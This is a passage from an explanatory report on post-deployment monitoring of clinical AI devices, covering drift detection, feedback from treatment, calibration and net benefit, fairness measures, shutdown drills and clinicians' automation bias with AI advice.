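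Another solution treats the test as a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that at most half of hospital A's flags are false. The gambler's money grows by 10% with each false flag and shrinks by 10% with each correct one. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If 55% of the flags are false, the gambler reaches £20 after about 600 flags on average, or about six weeks.

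This simple version is slow to detect a later decline because the gambler's money dwindles while the device performs well. After a good year, the gambler would need about another year of bad performance just to get back to £1. A hospital could restart the bet every three months, but each restart brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists several recent methods for monitoring a model's errors continuously, including one based on betting and one that allows for labels that arrive late.

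### Testing with few labels

Labels, the reference standard's answers for individual patients, are expensive because someone usually has to establish them by hand. Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of tests meant to use as few labels as possible. Their position paper contains no experiments and does not cover generative models.

The first stage tests whether the data have changed since before deployment. If they have, the second stage tests whether performance has dropped by more than clinicians would tolerate:

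H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

One test compares the model's performance before deployment (*M*₀) with its performance now (*M*₁) and raises an alarm if it has fallen by more than τ, the largest acceptable drop. This margin prevents alarms over trivial changes. After an alarm, the hospital looks for the group of patients with the biggest decline, so that it can collect labels and recalibrate the model for that group. A separate test checks whether the model is now wrong about different patients, because average performance can stay level while one group does worse.

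Suppose a device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and the hospital tolerates a drop of 5 points. With 200 confirmed cases from each period, the drop exceeds the margin by only about 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.64 needed to trigger an alarm. The device would stay in use although it now misses twice as many cases. With 400 cases from each period, the drop exceeds the margin by 2 standard errors, which triggers the alarm. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the device is fine. It could reverse the test and require evidence that any drop is within the tolerated margin, as the makers of Fibresolve did for their update.

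The order of the stages is also risky, because concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged and Dolin and colleagues' own test for it needs labels. If a hospital had run the first stage on inputs alone to save money, and checked performance only after an alarm, it would have missed the decline in the simulation in which 22 monitors raised no alarm.

Dolin and colleagues suggest several ways to monitor performance with fewer labels. Sequential tests let a hospital stop collecting labels once there is enough evidence to tell whether performance has declined. Active labelling sends experts the most informative cases, often those where the model is least certain. This can detect a decline faster, but it would miss a model that has become confidently wrong unless some of the cases are chosen at random.

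Surrogate labels are easily obtained substitutes for the true labels, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that, like the Royal College of Radiologists' audit, compares a device's output with radiologists' reports. The system uses a language model to extract the diagnoses from the reports. The review cautions that the labels may be wrong.

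A small number of expert labels can correct for that. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents software that combines many surrogate labels with a few human ones and lets users check for an alarm as often as they like. In its basic form, the correction is:

error rate = surrogate rate in all cases + (expert rate − surrogate rate) in the checked cases

Suppose a language model flags a device as wrong in 9% of 5,000 cases. Radiologists review a random 200 of those cases and find errors in 11%, while the model flags errors in 8% of the same 200. The corrected estimate of the device's error rate is 9 + (11 − 8), or 12%.

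### Drift in the veterans' risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration gives its primary care patients a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which estimates their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The score is a population risk tool, not a cleared device, but it shows how the performance of a fixed formula can change over several years.

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the same version of the formula to records from each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked who had been hospitalised or had died by the following March. The study covers 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. In the main analysis, the formula flagged the 10% of veterans with the highest scores. The figures below come from the study or were calculated from its counts.

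| December | Veterans with the outcome | Flagged veterans with the outcome | Veterans with the outcome whom the score flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift on any measure from 2016 to 2018, before the pandemic. From 2016 to 2020, the positive predictive value fell by 4 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.1), which they translate into 18,288 more false positives. Overall accuracy and AUC stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only those two measures would have missed the decline.

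Kolla and colleagues associate the decline with the pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. The largest single-year fall came with the December 2019 scores. The outcomes for those scores ran to March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the last few weeks. The fall also lies outside both of the study's shorter periods, because one ends with the 2018 scores and the other starts from the 2019 scores.

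Based on the table, most of the decline seems to have a simpler explanation, which is that the outcome became rarer. A difference in how common the outcome was also explained the difference between hospitals A and B. If the score had still identified 48.4% of cases, as it did in 2016, but the outcome had been as rare as it was in 2020, the positive predictive value would have been 14.4%. The study found 14.3%, so the score was still about as good at identifying veterans at risk.

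Nineteen of the inputs also shifted noticeably, including telehealth use and hospital stays. Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the score without the inputs they had linked to the drift, but performance fell just as much, so removing the shifted inputs would not have fixed the problem. Because of the drift, the predicted risks were wrong for the veterans with the highest scores, and among flagged veterans who received a palliative care visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

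### Labels that come late or never

Kolla and colleagues needed 90 days of follow-up for each score. Breast screening needs much longer follow-up, because a cancer that everyone missed may be found only at the next screening, three years later. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months in the part of their study that used old scans. In the silent run, they could count only cancers found in the current round of screening, 73 in 9,266 women. Results varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues warn that drift is difficult to detect.

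*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also measured how delays in learning true outcomes affect an alarm that depends on them. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off shortly after performance began to decline. A one-week delay pushed the alarm back by several simulation steps. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

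Some cases never get a label. A patient whose collapsed lung was missed may recover at home without another scan, or go to a different hospital. If a device predicts an event and treatment prevents it, the hospital can't tell whether the prediction was correct.

### When good treatment looks like bad prediction

Suppose a deterioration alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without extra care. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the 40 cases, so only 20 patients get worse. The hospital's records show a precision of 20%, and a monitoring chart with an expected precision of 40% raises an alarm, although the alert is working as intended.

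observed precision = precision without treatment × (1 − share of cases that treatment prevents)

The hospital would also see 20% if the device had become half as precise and the treatment did nothing. The outcomes alone can't distinguish the two. (A device that detects a condition already present largely avoids this problem, since later treatment doesn't change what was on the X-ray.)

If the hospital responds by retraining the model on its recent records, it can make the problem worse. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which lower the risk. A model retrained on the records of these treated patients would give similar patients lower scores, and doctors might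 then not offer them statins.

Feng and colleagues try to avoid this problem by monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment. This works if the monitor includes all the relevant information that doctors use to decide whom to treat, such as the score. In practice, doctors also respond to signs that the monitor may not include, such as a patient looking grey. Among patients with a score of 40%, those who receive no extra treatment may then be the healthier ones, and perhaps only 25% of them get worse. Feng and colleagues show that the monitor can still work if the effect of doctors' selection stays the same over time. A rise from 25% to 35% would then signal a change, even though neither figure is correct for all patients with that score.

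But the method works poorly when clinicians rely on the device too much. If they treat nearly everyone above a certain score, hardly any untreated high-risk patients are left to monitor. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, this substantially delayed the alarm when the change was concentrated in high-risk patients.

### When a harmful prediction looks accurate

The opposite error is to leave a device in place because its predictions keep coming true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model to predict who will survive six months and reserves radiotherapy for those patients. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But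 fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each type:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

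Twenty more people die within six months, but the model appears to perform better than before because the deaths are among patients it had already marked as likely to die. These deaths widen the gap in death rates between those patients and the rest.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC is good news. In the cancer centre, where everyone used to receive the treatment and only those with a good outlook now do, a rise indicates harm. For a deterioration alert that brings extra care to high-risk patients when nobody received it before, a fall indicates benefit. These rules assume a very simple world with one yes-or-no feature, a stable mix of patients, and a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one. They don't tell a real hospital how to read its own figures, but they do refute the idea that a steady AUC proves safety.

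Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, would at least show that something had changed. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and now 20% survive. But a successful alert also worsens calibration, by preventing the events it predicts. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment has not changed outcomes.

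Retraining can make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. If the model excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant because few of them have survived, even fewer will survive, and nobody will notice if better technology could now save them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this obstacle to learning as the core of the problem.

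### Withholding alerts, and what it costs

The most direct way to learn what would happen without the device is to withhold its output for some patients, chosen at random. Patients in this "hold-out set" receive the usual care without the score, so their outcomes can show whether the predictions are still accurate. Their data can also be used for retraining, since the device's output has not influenced their care.

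Suppose the deterioration alert would flag 1,000 patients a year, and the hospital withholds the alert for 100 of them. About 40 of these will get worse. Treatment after an alert could have prevented 20 of those cases, though staff on their normal rounds would catch some of the 20 anyway. The hospital would learn the alert's precision to within about 10 percentage points, but few doctors would want to explain to a patient's family that the alert was withheld for this reason.

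Chislett and colleagues think hold-out sets are often necessary, but they call withholding the Epic sepsis model's scores a gross violation of research ethics, because the danger is immediate and the patients are too ill to consent freely. They are more open to a hold-out set for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency admissions over the coming year. In that setting, family doctors have many other reasons to act and more time to do so, and any harm from a missing score is likely to be small.

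Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Withholding scores from whole clinics or regions treats neighbours alike, but makes care depend on where people live. It resembles the cluster-randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, in which some caregivers have access to the model and others don't. But doctors usually justify a trial by uncertainty about which group will do better, and a hospital loses that justification once it knows that the alert helps.

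Causal adjustment doesn't require hospitals to withhold scores or alerts. Analysts use records of who received which treatment, and why, to estimate what would have happened without them. Chislett and colleagues object that health systems don't record enough to do this, because nobody notes how much a score influenced a decision to operate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, but someone would still have to identify those outcomes. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) concedes that hold-out sets look "ethically tenuous" in medicine and defends them mainly on the grounds that many settings have no workable alternative. If a hospital never withholds a score and keeps retraining on its own results, every later patient may receive a worse prediction, and those patients haven't consented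 either.

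## Which measures capture trustworthiness beyond accuracy?

A hospital that monitored only accuracy and AUC would have missed the decline in the veterans' risk score. Other measures can show whether a device's predictions are good enough to act on, who is affected by its errors, who does the extra work, and how quickly someone could stop the device if it went wrong.

### Are the predicted risks the right size?

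*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 measures and calculates them for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. This estimate helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. The test data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

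ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91, but the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then have a predicted risk below 1%.

Calibration measures check the size of the risks. The simplest is the observed-to-expected ratio:

observed-to-expected ratio = number of patients with the condition ÷ sum of the predicted risks

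For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.29), so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Two further measures come from fitting a line to the patients' results:

log odds of the condition = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the actual odds of cancer were about 2.25 times the predicted odds (e^0.81). If that ratio held at every level of risk, a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 20%.

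The calibration slope is the value of *b* when the analyst lets it vary, and it should be 1. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.5 and *a* is 0. Patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a real risk of 25%. The predictions are too extreme in both directions, yet if the two groups are the same size, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), which is close to 1, so its main fault was that its predicted risks were too low.

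A model can pass all three checks and still predict the wrong risks in the middle of its range. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency at each level of predicted risk. The plot needs known outcomes, and early guidance suggested at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. It also needs the predicted risks, so if a device shows only a flag, a hospital can't check calibration unless the maker releases the scores.

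Researchers often don't report calibration. Of the 71 studies in *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, 30 did not report it. These studies covered research models for one disease, so the figure may not apply to devices on sale.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can be well calibrated after deployment and still harm patients. If the cancer centre in the earlier example recalibrated its model to match the lower survival of the patients who had lost their radiotherapy, the predictions would be right, but the patients would still go without treatment.

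### Is using the device better than treating everyone?

Calibration measures also take no account of what a mistake costs. Net benefit does, by using the risk at which a doctor and patient would choose to act, *p*. Someone who would operate at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. A false positive therefore counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. In general:

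net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* patients.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and doctors would treat anyone whose risk of having it is at least 10%. A device flags 80 of the 100, along with 200 people who don't have the condition.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit | Accuracy |
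|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.100 = 0 | 10% |
| Treat those flagged | 80 | 200 | 0.080 − 0.022 = 0.058 | 78% |

Using the device is worth as much as finding 58 of the 100 patients without treating anyone unnecessarily. If the hospital chose the most accurate option, it would treat nobody.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a way to check this without the formula. Using the device is better than treating nobody if the condition is more common than the threshold *p* among the patients it flags, and better than treating everyone if the condition is less common than *p* among the rest. Here 29% of flagged patients and 3% of the rest have the condition, so the device passes both tests at a threshold of 10%. But if the treatment were so risky that doctors would treat only when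 the risk was at least 30%, the same flags would have a net benefit of −0.006, and treating nobody would be better.

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference looks small and is easier to judge in numbers of patients. ADNEX would have spared 296 women with benign tumours from advanced surgery, but it would have missed 20 cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, the missed cancers offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided, leaving a net gain equal to 116 operations avoided.

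The result depends on the threshold *p*, and people disagree about where to set it. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested values from 5% to 40%. Researchers can therefore draw a decision curve, which shows net benefit across the whole range. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple strategies throughout. Hoessly cautions that net benefit becomes arbitrary unless the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits of a specific treatment.

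Experts also disagree about how to show uncertainty. Hoessly advises plotting it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for measures other than net benefit, about which they note a recent debate. In the example with 1,000 patients, the 95% interval around 0.058 runs from about 0.040 to 0.075, and a hospital comparing two similar products would want to know that range.

Net benefit also assumes that staff act on every flag, that the treatment works as expected, and that every false flag does equal harm. On a real ward, nurses may stop responding to flags after many false ones.

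### Who bears the errors and the extra work?

Suppose a device finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs in men (90%) and 32 of 40 in women (80%). The gap is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 23, so the device may be equally good for both sexes or much worse for women. A hospital that reported "no significant difference" would be statistically correct but could badly mislead its female patients. The hospital would need about 380 confirmed cases from each sex to measure the gap to within 5 points.

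Few hospitals have that many cases, which is a reason to pool data. The American College of Radiology (2025) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects devices' outputs and radiologists' reports from many sites and can compare results across groups of patients. But its main reference standard is the radiologists' reports, so if radiologists and the device both miss more disease in women than in men, the registry will understate that gap.

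Even with plenty of data, a hospital has to decide which measure should be equal across groups. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, describe one common standard, equalised odds, as a way to find differences in error rates between groups. It requires the same sensitivity and the same specificity in each group. Another reasonable standard is that a flag should be equally likely to be right in each group. A device generally can't meet both standards if the condition is more common in one group.

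Take the device at hospitals A and B, with its 90% sensitivity and specificity. If 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones have the condition, it meets the first standard, but its flags are right half the time for older patients and far less often for younger ones. The general relationship is:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV)/PPV × prevalence/(1 − prevalence)

where PPV is the positive predictive value. If sensitivity and PPV are the same in both groups but prevalence differs, then the false-positive rates have to differ too, unless the device never raises a false flag. To make flags right half the time for younger patients without losing sensitivity, the device would have to cut their false-positive rate from 10% to 1.8%.

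The hospital therefore has to choose a measure based on the harm an error could cause. If the main danger is an untreated collapsed lung, equal sensitivity matters most. If a flag leads to a risky biopsy, equally reliable flags matter more. The hospital should choose before it sees the results. It should also look at the figures for each group as well as the gap between them, because a maker can close the gap by making the device worse for the group it serves better.

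#### Alerts

The number of alerts per true case measures the burden on staff. Calculating it requires a log of every alert and a reliable diagnosis for each patient, and the result depends on what counts as an alert. For Epic's newer sepsis model, the ratio was about 7 when counted by hospital stay but about 25 when counted by individual alert.

The ratio of alerts to true cases also omits the total number of alerts. A device with four alerts per true case may be easier for a nurse to manage than one with two if it gives 4 alerts a night rather than 60. The American College of Radiology notes that alert volume, batching and overnight use all affect how often clinicians override a device.

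A count of alerts doesn't include the burden on patients. According to MedTech Dive, Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that patients experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress. She said these rarely appear in traditional measures. A hospital could count some of them, for example by recording the follow-up scans and appointments of everyone wrongly flagged.

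#### Cases without an answer

A device may fail to process an image, or it may abstain, giving no result because its uncertainty is too high. Either can make the published sensitivity look better than the care patients receive.

Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung. The software can't process 10 of the X-rays, and it detects the collapsed lung in 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 90% on the images it read, but 81% across all 100 patients. The maker then updates it to give no answer on the 20 hardest of those 90 images. It now detects 67 of the remaining 70, so its sensitivity on the images it answers rises to 96%, while its sensitivity across all 100 patients falls to 67%.

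The update may still be an improvement if a radiologist promptly reads the 20 X-rays and knows that the software gave no answer. On many screens, an image the software never received could look the same as one it classified as normal. The hospital should report failures and abstentions as shares of all eligible patients. It should also report these shares by subgroup, because poor images may be more common among patients too ill to stand.

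### Does the control work?

Measures of control show whether a hospital could find and fix a problem. They apply to every type of device, and most don't require a diagnosis.

| Measure | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with a complete record | The AI log, and a separate count of eligible patients | Runs that left no record disappear if the log also supplies the total |
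| Share of uses within the authorised purpose | Patient's age, type of scan, reason for use | Image data can't show that a doctor used a worklist tool to rule out disease |
| Time from a fault's onset to its detection | Estimated start date, date of first alarm | Faults that nobody finds don't count, so a hospital that never looks has no delays |
| Time from detection to action | Date of first alarm, date the device was fixed or stopped | Staff can shorten it by logging the alarm late |
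| Result of a shutdown drill | Minutes until the last screen stops showing results; whether care continued safely | Staff may do well on a Tuesday afternoon with a week's notice |

Assess-AI illustrates the problem in the first row. The registry accepts only complete, correctly formatted records, so every record in it is complete. The useful figure is the share of eligible scans that reach the registry, which the American College of Radiology says sites can use the system to check.

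In two studies already discussed, correcting the threshold of the London mammogram system took about two weeks, and the San Francisco chart took about half a year to raise an alarm. The first study was a silent trial and the second analyzed past records, so neither shows how quickly a hospital would act in ordinary use.

The two radiology societies that wrote to the FDA in 2025 describe procedures for these situations but report no results, such as figures on complete records, authorised use or shutdown drills. The American College of Radiology recommends a temporary rollback or suspension when patients are at risk, then an evaluation period before full use resumes. The Radiological Society of North America says that a hospital may need to disable a failing model and reintroduce it after confirming the repair (RSNA (2025)).

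The delays matter because patients keep arriving:

patients exposed to a fault = patients per day × (days to detection + days to action)

RSNA describes monthly comparisons with other hospitals and yearly human reviews. Suppose a device reads 100 X-rays a day and develops a fault at a random time. If the fault is obvious at the next check, a hospital that checks monthly would find it after 15 days on average. If the hospital took another week to act, about 2,200 patients would be exposed to the fault. With only the yearly review, about 19,000 would be exposed.

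A hospital can test its monitoring without waiting for a real fault. It could run copies of old X-rays with known collapsed lungs through a test version of the device made to miss them, and time how long the monitoring team takes to notice. This would also reveal faults the team never detects, which are missing from the hospital's ordinary records.

### The trouble with a single trust score

Managers may well ask for one number that combines a dozen measures. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) included a question about how people weight their measures. RSNA's answer listed qualities such as clinical validity and reliability, but gave no weights. The American College of Radiology replied that weights depend on the use and the risk. It would tolerate fewer misses for critical findings, and fewer false positives when a radiologist has to verify several AI results.

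Suppose a hospital scores two devices out of 100. Device X predicts very well, but nobody can switch it off. Device Y is mediocre on every measure.

| | Device X | Device Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 95 | 75 |
| Fairness and burden | 90 | 75 |
| Control | 40 | 75 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 75 | 75 |
| **Total if prediction counts for half** | 80 | 75 |
| **Total if control counts for half** | 66 | 75 |

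Which device scores best depends on the weights, and people with different interests will choose different weights. The ten developers in the Parkinson's survey rated accuracy well above traceability, so weights based on their ratings would probably give device X the best score.

Net benefit also combines two measures into one, but its weight reflects something doctors can debate: how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each necessary one. It is much harder to say how many points of calibration would make up for a failed shutdown drill. A hospital can avoid that question by setting a minimum for each measure. Device X would then fail on control, whatever its other scores. Setting the minimums also takes judgement, but it prevents an average from hiding a failure.

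Some scores would also mix trust with trustworthiness. RSNA includes "user trust metrics" among its indicators of a device's stability over time. These are worth collecting, because a sudden fall in trust may be the first sign of a fault. But if they count towards a total, the total will rise when users trust a device more, even if it is no more accurate.

### When a measure becomes a target

People judged on a number find ways to improve it, and some of those ways make care worse. If a hospital rewards a department for fewer alerts per true case, the easiest response is to raise the alert threshold, as the hospital did in the invented case of the missed lung cancer. If it rewards complete records, staff can fill the empty fields with "unknown".

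For predictions, statisticians can partly guard against this by using "proper" measures. A measure is proper if, on average, no other predictions can score better than the true probabilities, so a maker can't expect to improve its score by distorting the risks. Accuracy is usually not proper, and neither is F1, a popular score that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

ADNEX predicted risks that were too low, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it on the test data. The strictly proper measures all improved, but accuracy and F1 got markedly worse. The higher predicted risks had pushed more women above the 10% threshold, which caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. A company choosing the version with the best accuracy would therefore have kept the uncorrected model.

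Drills and logs have no such defence against cheating, but a hospital can pair each target with a measure that would get worse if someone cheated. For example, it can pair alerts per true case with sensitivity, or time to action with an independent check of when the first complaint arrived. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish their analysis plans in advance, so that they can't pick the most favourable measures afterwards.

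### A common set, or different measures for each use?

Hospitals and health informatics specialists have asked the FDA for more standardisation. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) calls for risk-based vendor standards that include performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) wants measures that go beyond accuracy and have shared definitions, so that different sites can reproduce each other's assessments.

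The makers' trade groups disagree. AdvaMed told the FDA that there is no "one-size-fits all" approach to monitoring and that new requirements could duplicate existing ones. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that makers already have to collect feedback, handle complaints and control faulty products. MedTech Dive reported that the same group suggested locked models may not need monitoring after sale. But the London mammogram system's recall rate went wrong even though its software hadn't changed.

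The strongest argument for a common set of measures is that it would help buyers choose between products. A buyer can't compare two products if one maker reports sensitivity by patient and the other by image, or if only one counts failed scans. Small hospitals would gain most, because they often lack the staff to design their own measures. A shared vocabulary would also help, and *AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation* discusses a 2026 taxonomy that offers standard descriptions of the measures.

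But AdvaMed has a point about predictions. Van Calster and colleagues propose a core set of the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the condition. These measures suit a model that gives a probability of one event, but not a device that drafts reports, which has no single probability to calibrate, or one that marks spots on a scan, because nobody can count the spots it correctly left unmarked. The American College of Radiology adds that a radiologist often can't verify a device's measurements without a lot of manual work.

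A hospital can use the same measures of control, such as the time a shutdown takes or the number of missing records, for a sepsis alert, a nodule detector and a report writer. Regulators could therefore require one short set of control measures for all devices, with common definitions for failed inputs and subgroup results, and set prediction measures and acceptable limits separately for each use. The makers of a sepsis alert and a nodule detector would then report different kinds of accuracy, but a hospital could still compare how long each maker took to fix its last fault.

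## What does a clinician's review add, and what replaces it when the device acts alone?

Hospitals often defend an AI-supported decision by pointing out that a clinician makes it. In their instructions, makers of radiology devices also typically hold the professional responsible for every resulting decision, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

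A clinician's review protects the patient only if the clinician could realistically have disagreed with the AI. A radiologist with 100 X-rays to check in an hour has 36 seconds for each. The radiologist also needs the image and the patient's history, not just the AI's score, and enough skill to read the image unaided. Disagreeing also has to be safe for the radiologist. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London suggests that an expert who would have to defend overruling the AI after a mistake might find it "a less risky thing to simply agree with the AI" (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*).

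### Why the override rate isn't enough

How often clinicians override a device doesn't show whether their reliance on it is appropriate, with right outputs accepted and wrong ones rejected. Suppose the collapsed-lung device gives a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 X-rays and is right about 900 of them. Two radiologists review all of its answers:

| | Device right (900) | Device wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
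| Radiologist A accepts | 880 | 20 |
| Radiologist A rejects | 20 | 80 |
| Radiologist B accepts | 810 | 90 |
| Radiologist B rejects | 90 | 10 |

Both override the device 100 times, a rate of 10%. But A ends up with 960 correct answers and B with 820, fewer than the 900 the device would have got right alone. B could have done as well by rejecting every tenth answer without looking. For yes-or-no answers:

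correct answers gained by review = wrong outputs rejected − right outputs rejected

With a device that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer has to reject wrong outputs at nine times the rate of right ones just to break even. With a device that is right 99% of the time, it is 99 times. (This counts all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are.)

The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to track how often radiologists and the AI disagree and to assess the clinical impact. Assessing the impact takes more work because someone has to find out who was right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, checked this for 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76. That is reassuring about their decisions to reject the AI's output,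 but a hospital also needs to know how often clinicians accept a wrong output, and it can't learn that from cases where they disagreed with the AI.

### Giving clinicians wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

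Newer experiments use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

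The doctors who got flawed advice on three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

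In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients chosen to be difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only a random subset. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the doctor could see it and in 38.8% if not.

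So doctors often make the same mistake as the AI without having seen its answer, presumably because some cases mislead both. An experiment that counts every shared mistake as automation bias will exaggerate the problem. The 17-point difference here could also be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 0.89 to 5.19). Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The research group has ties to the assistant's maker, Medsys AI.

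How the AI presents its advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation accompanying the advice was correct.

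| Form of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors. They may be right, but the 4 errors the model made in 20 cases when it reasoned step by step may have been easier to catch than the 7 it made when it gave a ranked list. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, though they note that this also removed the cases where advice could make the most difference.

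The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists in the study, so the radiologists who received its advice rejected more of its correct diagnoses than they corrected wrong ones.

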